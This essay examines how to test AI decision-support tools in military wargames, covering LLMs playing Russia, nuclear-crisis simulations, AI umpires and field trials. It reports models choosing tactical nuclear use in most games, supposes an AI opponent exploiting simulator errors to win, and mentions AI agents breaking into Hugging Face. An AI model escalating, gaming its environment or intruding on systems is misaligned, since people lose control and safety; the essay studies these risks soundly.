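In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University, which had run the Taiwan Strait game, tested an LLM as Red. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the game, in which 15 defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0. In the scenario, the crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The human players had no AI tool of their own because the aim was to test Red.

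In each of the five turns, the model had to make a single national decision, which could combine several actions. Its prompt listed Russia's priorities and assigned each institution a weight, with the Putin regime's the highest. A penalty for escalation averaged the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. The model also had to write a short rationale and a one-line summary of each institution's view. A gamemaster checked the output for obvious errors but did not rewrite the decisions. The NATO players had 30 minutes per turn to agree on a response by majority.

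Attachés and outside experts on Russia found much of the AI's behaviour credible, especially its preference for ambiguous actions that Russia could deny. When Norway tried to board the platform, the AI blocked the way with armed coast guard vessels, protested to the UN Security Council and banned exports of Arctic crude oil. It also released staged footage of the boarding and began covert underwater operations. This divided the NATO players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument.

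The experts' main complaint was that the AI was too reasonable. It never made a nuclear threat, contacted another leader privately or reacted out of proportion, all of which they would expect from the Kremlin. Wolfe partly blames the prompt, which penalised escalation and described Russia's institutions but not how Putin makes decisions. Some moves had no clear purpose, such as a proposal for an environmental conference. Others rested on factual errors. The AI offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland. It also justified a "safety zone" by citing a maritime convention that does not provide for one, as the Latvian attaché pointed out.

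Some participants thought the AI kept up its pressure whatever NATO did. The prompt included instructions to adjust, for example by adding 0.1 to the defence ministry's weight after a military act by NATO, but these changes had little effect. A hypothetical calculation shows why. Suppose the ministry has a weight of 0.3 and scores a show of force at 8 and a diplomatic protest at 4, while the other institutions, with a combined weight of 0.7, score them at 4 and 7. The protest scores higher overall, by 6.1 to 5.2. If the ministry's weight rises to 0.4 and the others' falls to 0.6, the protest still scores higher, by 5.8 to 5.6. An LLM may not do this arithmetic, since the weights are only part of the text it reads.

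The game shows that an LLM can give experienced officers hard problems to argue about. It is weaker evidence that the AI behaved like Russia. The judges knew they were assessing an AI, and no human played Red in the same crisis for comparison. Human experts playing Russia might also have seemed too reasonable to other experts.

### The Mindgame tournament

The US Marine Corps is preparing a much larger trial of an AI opponent. *Military service members to square off against AI in ‘Mindgame’ tournament* (Harper, 2026) reports that Marine Corps University announced the online contest in October 2026. Play is due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet. The company Strategy Robot built the AI. The Marine Corps says the AI uses computational game theory to generate, evaluate and adapt plans instead of following a script.

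MeriTalk's *Marine Corps’ New ‘Fight Club’ Pits Humans Against AI* (2026) describes two scenarios, one between two carrier strike groups and one involving a drone swarm. Players can face the AI many times, but they must complete at least five games in each scenario to qualify for the final standings. Only their five best scores in each scenario will count.

That rule makes sense for a contest because it encourages people to practise and take risks, but it would distort a comparison of people with the AI. If a player's scores vary by luck alone, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best five of 20 games will average about 12 points more than the player's true average. A player who stops after five games gets no such bonus. Researchers would need every game's score, in order, which could show whether people learn to beat the AI and how many games that takes.

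Players will also be able to discuss their completed games with an LLM that identifies strengths and weaknesses. The organisers could test this tool by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the players. If everyone has it, or if keen players use it most, higher scores among its users will be weak evidence that it helped.

### Does an AI Red behave like a human one?

The most careful comparison of LLMs with human experts is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same Taiwan Strait crisis to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). Both groups advised the American president, and they never played against each other. In the second of two moves, an autonomous American weapon had killed Chinese militia sailors by mistake, and the players had to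 plan what to do next.

The researchers compared how often people and models chose each of 21 actions. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. Behaviour may still have differed on those actions, because with only 48 human games and 80 simulated ones, a gap of 15 percentage points would often not be statistically significant. The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the fewest significant differences from people, yet it was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels.

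Instructions sometimes had the opposite of their intended effect. GPT-3.5 chose to fire more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. Descriptions of the players had no detectable effect, and a team of "strict pacifists" acted much like a team of "aggressive sociopaths". Brennan and colleagues found that personas did change how their LLMs behaved, but a small model, Mistral 7B, often drifted towards negotiation even when this contradicted its persona, while GPT-3.5 did so less. The findings may differ because Lamparth and colleagues had one model write the dialogue for a whole team, while in Snow Globe each persona is a separate player.

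Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play both sides of a nuclear crisis. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, mostly against each other. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. It picked from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and a random accident occasionally replaced an action with a more violent one.

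League and Dawson's War on the Rocks article on analytic wargames reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of Payne's simulations. Payne gives 95 per cent as the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts and demonstrations. Claude crossed the threshold of tactical use in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. The article's figure could still be right for games in which at least one side crossed that threshold. Either way, the models used nuclear weapons very often. None of them chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent.

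All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times the model had picked a lower option and the simulation's accident rule raised that choice to all-out war. Counting only the final outcomes would make it look as if GPT-5.2 had chosen all-out war.

League and Dawson got different results when they put two nuclear-armed AI players into a border dispute and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers then gave Red tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The game turned nuclear only when Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the model's disposition, may cause escalation.

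They played only a few games with each version and acknowledge that these cannot settle the question. A few games can still be informative if the results differ sharply between versions. Suppose they had played three games with each of three versions, and nuclear weapons were used in all three games that gave Red an objective and in none of the other six. A split that clean would arise by chance about one time in 84, so it would be good evidence that the objective mattered for that model in that crisis. But six games without nuclear use are compatible with a true rate of almost 40 per cent, so they would not show that the model was safe without an objective.

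These games also cannot show why their results differ from Payne's, because his players had goals and chose from a menu, while League and Dawson's first players had neither. Payne's results suggest that both the game and the model matter. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one, although Payne notes that the scenarios also differed in other ways. Without deadlines, Claude won all its games by escalating steadily, while GPT-5.2 mostly held back and lost.

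An experiment could separate the causes by testing three models with every combination of goal or no goal and menu or free text. Playing 100 games of each of the 12 combinations would take 1,200 games and measure each rate of nuclear use to within about 10 percentage points. League and Dawson say that hundreds of games take hours when AI plays both sides.

The answer matters for testing decision-support tools as well as for nuclear strategy. A tool that always predicts an attack will score well against a Red that attacks whenever it has a goal. The Arctic Red had the opposite bias, so a tool that never predicted anything drastic would have scored well against it.

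### What changes when Red is software

A two-hour battle still takes two hours if people command Blue, but copies of an AI Red can play many battles at once. If ten Blue commanders in separate rooms each played two games a day against a copy of the same Red, the 154 games that RAID's comparison needed would take eight days instead of about 60. The organisers would still have to find ten commanders, their operators and enough human staffs for the control games.

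An AI Red can also play one game with a description of Blue's tool and the next without it, whereas human players cannot forget what they have read. Red is therefore equally skilled in both games. The organisers need to save a frozen version of Red, as they do with the tool.

Many programs trained by self-play choose their moves with known probabilities. If Red does this, analysts can also correct Blue's score for the luck in Red's choices, as poker researchers do.

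Extra games against a single Red have limited value, though. Suppose a tool's advantage over a staff varies between opponents with a standard deviation of 6 points, and the result of each pair of games varies around that advantage with a standard deviation of 10. After 1,000 pairs against one Red, the organisers know the advantage against that Red precisely, but their estimate for opponents in general still has a standard error of 6 points. With only 150 pairs, split equally among five Reds, the standard error is 2.8. This assumes that the five Reds differ as much as real opponents do, and five prompts for the same LLM probably would not.

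**Blue learns Red's habits.** If an AI Red attacks the town from the south in seven games out of ten, a commander will have noticed after 20 games and will keep the reserve in the south whatever the tool recommends. A good tool would then seem useless, while an adaptive tool might learn the same habit and seem better than it would against other opponents. Designers can make Red harder to predict. Ataraxos, for example, was trained to vary its set-ups and moves, and Niemeijer won only once against it despite having three weeks to study it between games. Organisers can also limit how often each commander meets the same Red, and use an unfamiliar one for the last few games.

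An AI playing Red may learn to exploit errors in the simulator. Over thousands of battles, for example, it may find that a rocket team standing in a doorway can fire but can't be hit. Red will win many games this way, and observers will blame Blue's decision-support tool. One check is to use the same trick against a human Blue staff working without the tool. If both lose equally badly, the weakness isn't specific to the tool, and an expert can judge whether the trick would work in a real street. If Blue loses only with the tool, the organisers should still repeat the trick in a different simulator, because the tool may have learned to rely on the same error.

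If the same LLM powers both Red and the decision-support tool, Red may fail to think of the approach that the tool neglects. The tool may also predict Red unusually well, since it only has to predict what it would do itself. Payne saw GPT-5.2 misread a different model. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had signalled, GPT-5.2 put this down to poor judgement, but Payne thinks it was a deliberate strategy. To measure the effect, organisers can build a tool and a Red on each of two models and test every pairing. If each tool predicts 80 per cent of the moves of the Red that shares its model but 60 per cent of the other Red's, the lower figure is the better guide to how well it would predict a human enemy.

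### Attackers that learn like people

A program may need millions of games to find a weakness, while a human enemy may have a dozen battles. The program can show that the weakness exists, but not how soon an enemy would find it. For that, testers can build a Red that learns at a human pace. A simple version gives each tactic a value, V, and updates it whenever Red uses the tactic and gets a result, r:

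V ← V + α(r − V)

The learning rate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the latest result changes a tactic's value. If α is 0.3 and a feint starts with a value of 50, a result of 80 raises the value to 59, and a result of 20 in the next battle lowers it to about 47. Red usually chooses the tactic with the highest value but sometimes tries another. Testers can use records of human Red cells to estimate α and how often Red tries another tactic.

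Suppose Red knows ten deceptions, only one of which fools the tool, and tries one per battle. If it tries them in random order, it will take 5.5 battles on average to find the one that works. A Red that learns from each failure which kinds of deception don't work would find it sooner, and one that mistakes a lucky win for a good tactic would find it later. The army could then estimate how many battles it has before it must change the tool.

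An LLM can also have human-like memory. In Payne's games, the models' records of old moves faded with time, except for moves where an opponent had gone far beyond its stated intentions, since people tend to remember betrayals. This makes an opponent's memory more realistic, but only a comparison with human players can show whether the opponent learns at the same speed as a person.

### Checking an AI Red

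The most direct check is a blind comparison, in which Blue plays some games against a human Red and some against the AI without knowing which is which. The control cell passes on both sides' moves in the same format and delays the AI's moves to match human speed, because a fast reply would reveal which Red was the AI. (Some players in the Arctic game said the AI's speed had put them under constant pressure.) After each game, the players guess which they faced. If they couldn't tell the two Reds apart, they would get 15 or more of 20 guesses right only about 2% of the time.

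An AI Red should lead testers to the same conclusion about the tool as human Reds do. This matters more than whether it passes for human, since a dull human player would pass too. If the tool beats a staff by 3 points against human Reds and by 10 against the AI, testing against the AI overstates the tool's advantage. Testers can also plant a known weakness in a copy of the tool and compare how long human and AI Reds take to find it.

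The human and AI Reds should choose each action at similar rates, within limits that the organisers set before the games. The organisers should also compare what each Red does next in similar situations, because two Reds can match in overall rates and still react differently. In the study by Lamparth and colleagues, human teams that chose de-escalation in the first move chose aggression in the second 65 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-4o. A tool that learned from GPT-4o to expect aggression after de-escalation would be wrong more often about people than about GPT-4o.

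To test how sensitive Red is to its prompt, organisers can reword the prompt without changing its meaning. Red's behaviour should stay about the same. They can then change Red's goal, and its behaviour should change to fit. For example, Red should take fewer risks when told to preserve its forces. GPT-3.5, by contrast, fired more often when told to avoid escalation. If Red's behaviour doesn't change, organisers should check that the new instruction reached the model.

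Finally, the organisers should repeat some of the games with Reds built on different models, preferably from different companies, including at least one that is not an LLM. If the tool beats its human baseline against all of them, the result is less likely to depend on one model's peculiarities. Models trained on much the same text may still share peculiarities, so the comparison with people is still needed.

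### Automated search and human confirmation

Some evaluations leave people out altogether. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, present COA-Bench, a small benchmark in which programs write both sides' plans and formulas score them. It has 50 invented scenarios, including air-defence, maritime and evacuation missions. The quality of a plan is:

q = 0.5 × effectiveness − 0.3 × cost − 0.2 × risk

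Blue's advantage is (q_Blue − q_Red + 2)/4, so 0.5 means the plans are equally good. Blue's plan stays fixed while Red generates several random responses and uses the one with the highest quality. Blue's advantage averages 0.516 when Red generates only one response, and falls to 0.485 with eight and 0.479 with 16. In a separate, simplified combat calculation, Blue wins 92 per cent of scenarios against a single response and 82 per cent against the best of eight.

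Vidra and colleagues conclude that a plan can look strong against one response and weaker when the opponent considers several. Their formula supports only a limited version of this because it scores each plan separately. Given the same set of responses, Red picks the same one whatever Blue has planned. Blue's advantage falls because the best of eight random plans is usually better than a single one, not because Red has found a flaw in Blue's plan. In the bomber example, by contrast, the missile battery was effective only if Red put it on the route Blue had chosen. A benchmark for decision-support tools needs a score that depends on how the two plans interact.

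Vidra and colleagues call their benchmark synthetic and preliminary, and warn that its scores might reward plans that experts would reject. They also found that a setting meant to change how a scenario was framed had done nothing, which is why a test of sensitivity to framing had found none. Automated benchmarks are good at exposing faults like this, and developers can rerun them after every change to the software. But because no human commander takes part, they cannot show whether anyone would accept the tool's bad advice.

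One procedure uses AI to search for the tool's failures and people to confirm them. A program first plays against the tool 10,000 times in a fast simulation, in which a simple stand-in for the commander always follows the tool's advice. The program saves the battles that went worst for Blue. Blue did badly in some of these only through bad luck, so the program replays each with new random numbers and keeps only those where Blue still does badly. Analysts then group similar battles and discard those that depend on simulator errors or on tactics that no real enemy would accept.

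Suppose six tricks remain. For each one, the human Red cell runs ten short replays with the trick and ten without it, against commanders who are free to overrule the tool. At 12 replays a day, the 120 replays take ten days. Some tricks will fail because commanders see through them, and the developers can concentrate on the rest.

The Red cell should spend some of its time on free play, because the search can only find tricks that the simulator represents. If the simulator has no telephones, the search cannot find the trick of planting a false call. The cell should also replay a random sample of the situations in which the AI Red failed to beat the tool. If people succeed in 3 of 30, the search is missing real weaknesses, and the developers can study those three situations to see what the search lacks. If people succeed in none of the 30, as many as one in ten of the supposedly safe situations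 could still be beatable.

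## Umpires, simulations and the step to real use

Gaps in a simulator can hide a tool's weaknesses from Red, the opposing team. Adjudication can also distort a comparison between a tool and a human staff by rewarding or ignoring something that only one of them does well.

Suppose the simulator gives Red's rockets a 50 per cent chance of destroying any armoured vehicle that moves up to support Blue's infantry, and the tool's weapons data contain the same figure. The support adds 12 points to Blue's score and losing the vehicle takes away 40, so moving it up lowers the score by an average of 8 points (12 − 40 × 0.5 = −8). The tool therefore recommends keeping the vehicle back. The staff remember from real operations that such rockets hit about a quarter of the time, and they recommend moving it up. In the simulator, the tool's advice scores an average of 8 points more than the staff's. But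 if the staff are right about the rockets, their advice would be about 2 points better in a real war (12 − 40 × 0.25 = 2).

RAID ran this risk. It held its own figures for the range and lethality of weapons and the chances of spotting and killing a target. Ownby and Kott write that its developers used the simulator to learn both sides' capabilities and tactics, and the organisers then tested RAID in the same simulator. The simulator also produced some of the behaviour that RAID had to predict, because it turned the tasks Red's players gave their teams into a series of automatic actions. In some games RAID predicted the movements of 19 of the 20 Red teams to within one building. Some of that precision could have come from predicting the software, though the players still decided what their teams should do. A human staff can also learn how a simulator behaves, so none of this shows that RAID's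 lead was false.

Adjudication can also hide a real advantage. The 2005 games had no hidden units, so RAID could get no credit for finding them. If a game moves in one-hour turns, a warning that arrives ten minutes early may have no effect on the result.

Human umpires can favour one adviser without meaning to. Suppose an umpire makes 20 close calls in a game, each worth 4 points, and rules for Blue 5 percentage points more often when he knows that Blue has the AI. That adds 4 points to Blue's average score, more than the 3.2 points by which RAID led the staff in its second experiment. RAID's simulator settled combat from tables, which prevents this bias. Umpires should therefore not know which adviser Blue is using.

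### Rerunning the same decisions

Organisers can find out whether a result depends on the simulator by adjudicating the orders from the test and control games again under different rules. The tool has to keep its original data, because if developers retuned it for each set of rules, the result would again depend on the simulator.

In the example of the armoured vehicle, the tool's advice is 8 points better if rockets hit 50 per cent of the time, 4 points better at 40 per cent, no better at 30 per cent and 2 points worse at 25 per cent. The organisers therefore know to investigate the hit rate. If firing trials put it between 40 and 55 per cent, the tool's advice is still better, but if they can only narrow it to between 20 and 45 per cent, the game has not shown which adviser is better.

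Changing one number leaves the simulator's other assumptions in place, so organisers should also repeat some games in a simulator that the tool's developers have never used. Engineers will need to connect the tool to the new simulator and should check that any drop in performance does not come from a faulty connection.

Orders given under the old rules remain valid under the new ones for only a short stretch of a battle, because if a vehicle that was originally destroyed now survives, both commanders would have acted differently from then on. For longer stretches, new players must continue from a saved position under the new rules.

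### AI umpires

Rerunning decisions can also test an umpire. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, reran 378 scripted actions from nine games with AI umpires. The games concerned the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A player states the odds that an action will work, the umpire turns them into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only the umpire.

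In one case, the player claimed a 60 per cent chance of success and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro set its own target of 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

Rerunning the same AI umpire sometimes changed the outcome. When the umpires could only adjust the rulebook's numbers (semi-rigid adjudication), a second run changed 2.9 per cent of outcomes for Claude Opus 5 and 6.1 per cent for Gemini. When they set the target themselves (free adjudication), the figures were 15.9 and 13.5 per cent. The share of outcomes that changed was only about 3 percentage points higher when one AI replaced the other than when the same AI was rerun, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

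A panel of four AIs reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The total number of successes rose by only 8, so organisers who compared only the totals would have thought that the panel and the rulebook largely agreed.

A conclusion is more likely to hold when an umpire is rerun if it depends on many rulings. One of the exercise's findings, which depended on 190 rulings, appeared in all nine games on every umpire's first run and disappeared from only one game on a rerun. Another depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games in which it appeared changed each time Epstein reran an umpire. The result of a wargame is similarly fragile when one ruling decides whether Blue holds the town. If a rerun reverses 15 per cent of such rulings, about three games in 20 will have a different winner.

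Some obvious safeguards did not help. The panel's members disagreed about as much on rulings that matched the rulebook's outcome as on rulings that reversed it, so their disagreement was not a useful sign of a fragile result. They could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings.

Epstein recommends using fixed rules wherever possible and leaving only the rest to an AI. Organisers should also have the AI judge everything twice, record its reasons, report how often its two judgements differ, and count the rulings behind each conclusion. They should name both the model and the software around it.

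The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its single author tested an exercise from his own organisation. It had no human umpires or correct answers to compare against, so it measures consistency, not accuracy. A consistent method can still be unfair, and here the rulebook based its target on the player's own estimate of success, which gives an overconfident player an easier target. If an AI adviser gave plans an 80 per cent chance of success when a human staff would give them 60, this rule would favour the AI in every game.

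Epstein also cites research in which AI judges preferred text written by their own model. The same LLM should therefore not both advise Blue and umpire the game, and the control cell should rewrite both sides' orders in a standard format before they go to the umpire.

### AI that helps run the game

An AI umpire is part of the test equipment, and so is WarMatrix, an AI-powered system that the US Air Force uses to connect a wargame's models, data and procedures. Stassis (2026) reports in Military Times that its first operational use was in March 2026, at a two-week wargame in Alexandria, Virginia, with more than 150 participants. They played more than six moves, each covering 24 hours.

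In a press release, the Air Force says WarMatrix speeds up creating scenarios and makes it easier to trace how a game reached its results. Stassis reports no measurements or independent evaluation. The event introduced WarMatrix as a way of running wargames, so a successful event would not show that AI advice helps commanders.

At the end of 2025 the Air Force said it was looking for simulations that run 10,000 times faster than real time. At that speed a 24-hour move would take under nine seconds, and organisers could rerun the same orders under 100 combat models in about 15 minutes. This would make it much quicker to check simulator assumptions, provided that the models differ in ways that could affect the results.

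Software that runs a game needs the same controls as other test equipment. Organisers should freeze it for the whole experiment and use it identically in the test and control games. It also holds both sides' secrets, so they need to make sure the tool under test cannot read its data. If the software and the tool share a combat model, the tool may again predict the game better than it would predict a war.

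### Millennium Challenge 2002

Organisers can also influence a result by restricting Red. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a $250 million US Joint Forces Command exercise that combined simulation with live forces and involved 13,000 troops. It tested new ideas for networked warfare rather than a single advisory tool.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, a fictional state in the Persian Gulf. He sent orders by simulated motorcycle messengers and launched aircraft with light signals, so Blue's electronic surveillance had little to intercept. After Blue gave Red 24 hours to surrender, Red used small boats to locate Blue's fleet and fired a huge salvo of cruise missiles. In the simulation, the missiles sank 16 warships, including an aircraft carrier, and small boats then sank more.

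The organisers suspended the exercise, refloated the ships and changed the rules. They ordered Red to switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that Blue could destroy them, and forbade it to shoot down the aircraft bringing in Blue's airborne troops. Van Riper said they also banned certain weapons and had him reveal where some units were. He resigned partway through. Blue won, and a spokesman said the exercise had validated all of Blue's major concepts. The command's own report later acknowledged that the organisers had constrained Red "to the point where the end state was scripted".

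General Peter Pace defended the restart by saying that it provided 13 more days of experiments. Vice Admiral Marty Mayer, who ran the exercise, said that some constraints were needed to conduct parts of it. These are good reasons to refloat the fleet, since live troops had come to practise landings that needed it, but they don't justify treating Blue's later victory as evidence that its ideas would work against an unconstrained opponent.

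Red's early success is also unreliable evidence, because the simulation put ships unrealistically close to Red's weapons, delayed Blue's intelligence, and had faults that weakened the ships' defences. The organisers could have learned more by correcting these faults and letting Red attack again however it liked.

Restrictions on Red distort a test most when organisers choose them after seeing what Red can do. Suppose Red has six ways to beat Blue's AI tool. If the organisers ban each one after it works and replay the game, Blue will win the seventh game however weak the tool is. A report that counts only that game will give the false impression that Red could not beat the tool.

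Organisers should set Red's limits in writing before play starts, give the reasons, and publish both. Some limits are unavoidable, since live aircraft need safe airspace and troops have to go home on a certain date. If readers know that Red had to leave its radars on, they can judge how far the result applies to an enemy who would turn them off. Blue's players should learn only what a real commander would know about Red, because a Blue commander who knows that Red is not allowed to use the southern road can leave it unguarded. If publishing the list early would tell them more than that, the organisers can give it to independent reviewers and publish it after the last game.

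The rules should also specify when a game ends and what happens next. For example, if Red sinks Blue's fleet on the second day, the organisers record a Blue defeat, then refloat the ships and start a separate game with its own result.

### Pressure from sponsors

The organisation that pays for a wargame often wants a particular result. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports on a workshop where one team of experienced wargamers listed ways to design a game that would deceive a decision-maker. Several of these methods would work in a test of an advisory tool without anyone falsifying a score. The sponsor could lead Blue, or the tool's advocates could join the umpires. The organisers could leave out an awkward threat, such as electronic warfare, or use a simulation whose workings nobody else can inspect.

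The people responsible may sincerely believe in the tool. Downes-Martin and colleagues cite three conditions present in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the researchers think they already know the answer, their careers are under pressure, and nobody expects to reproduce their experiments exactly. All three are common in wargaming, which is a reason to take precautions but not proof of misconduct. RAID's funding, for example, depended on its results, and its manager co-wrote much of the published account of them.

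The workshop's main safeguard is an independent review board with real authority over the game's assumptions, data, play, adjudication and analysis. Outside monitors watch the staff and players during the game. Analysts vary questionable assumptions to see how much the result changes, and they document where their data came from. Sponsors may not play Blue or act as umpires.

Downes-Martin and colleagues want sponsors to play Red. Playing Red could show a sponsor how an enemy would attack a favourite idea, but a sponsor who wants the tool to succeed could play badly to help it. In a test of a tool, it would be safer for the sponsor to watch from outside the cells. The workshop's other recommendations are sensible but rest on its members' experience, since they did not measure how often sponsors distort games or whether the safeguards prevent it.

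### RAID in the field

In August 2007 DARPA took RAID to an Army experiment with real soldiers and vehicles, probably at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Kott and Milks place the experiment at Fort Monmouth, in the same state, but *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy’s) Mind* places it at Fort Dix and describes Fort Monmouth as the headquarters of the organisation running it. The Army Research Laboratory's *ARL Supports C4ISR On-The-Move Event 08* also places the following year's event in the series at Fort Dix.

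A company commander used RAID in a command vehicle, and the battalion's staff had it at a workstation. RAID read enemy sightings and friendly positions from the Army's existing command system, and answered dozens of requests during a typical mission of several hours. The soldiers gave "encouraging feedback", and the trial increased the Army's interest in the software. But neither account reports how accurate RAID's estimates were or whether they improved the company's performance. Kott and Milks explain elsewhere that experimenters can rarely control what happens in a live-force wargame, which is partly why their experiments used simulated battles.

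One of RAID's developers, Stilman Advanced Strategies, later built LG-RAID for smaller units. *Embedded Simulation to Prevent Tactical Surprise and Improve Soldier Performance* (Stevens, Eifert and colleagues, 2015) describes how experienced soldiers used it at Fort Dix in four missions involving reconnaissance, attack, defence and securing a route. Live actors and simulated units played the enemy. Computers at the command post and in a vehicle estimated where the enemy might be, and a handheld device warned small-unit leaders when their soldiers approached one of those places.

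The exercise was a useful engineering test. The software did not crash, and its messages did not slow the rest of the network. Soldiers who moved deeper into the woods lost radio contact with the vehicle, but their devices kept showing the last estimate they had received, which might be badly out of date if the enemy had moved. Radios and handheld devices also failed occasionally, which made the estimates less accurate, though Stevens and colleagues do not report by how much.

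The evidence that LG-RAID helped the soldiers comes from a questionnaire with 11 respondents. They gave it an average of 4.27 out of 5 for "prevention of tactical surprise", significantly above the midpoint of 3. But that score came from a question about whether the location of the estimated threat was easy to understand, so a soldier could reasonably have given it five points even if the estimate was wrong. The score for "soldier effectiveness", 3.82, came from a question about whether soldiers used, or would use, the software to plan missions.

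Stevens and colleagues conclude that soldiers rated LG-RAID as improving their performance and making surprise less likely, but this conclusion goes well beyond what the soldiers were asked. No unit did the missions without the software for comparison, and two of the five researchers worked for the company that made it. The researchers do not report how many warnings were correct, how many threats the software missed, or how often the enemy surprised anyone. They planned to develop objective measures of performance for the next exercise.

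### From a game result to a decision to field

An army could collect much of this missing evidence by running the tool during a live exercise without showing its advice to the soldiers. The tool would receive the exercise's real reports, with their delays and gaps, and the exercise staff, who know where the opposing force is, could check each estimate. They could also compare the tool with platoon leaders working from the same map. If both mark 40 possible ambush sites, and the tool finds six of ten real ambushes while the platoon leaders find seven, the tool has not improved on their judgment.

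Testers need many more missions to show that the tool prevents surprise. If the enemy surprises 40 per cent of patrols without the tool and 20 per cent with it, they need about 80 missions of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Fort Dix exercise ran four missions in five days, so 160 missions would take 200 days at that pace. Most armies would have to rely on wargames for much of the comparison.

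Live exercises can make those wargames more realistic. If sightings reached the tool within a minute in the wargame but take ten minutes over real radios, organisers can repeat the wargame with a ten-minute delay. They can also include missing reports and the time tired soldiers take to read a warning. If the tool's advantage disappears, the army needs to improve its radios before adopting the tool.

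A tool that keeps its advantage could go to a few units first, for the missions and conditions in which testers have tried it. The army should decide beforehand what would make it withdraw the tool, such as a certain rate of missed ambushes, and have someone other than the developer count them.

How much evidence an army needs before fielding a tool also depends on how much harm the tool's mistakes can do. A false warning that sends a patrol to check an empty building might waste 20 minutes, but a wrong recommendation to fire on a building could kill the people who live there. An army should therefore demand far stronger evidence for a tool that recommends targets.
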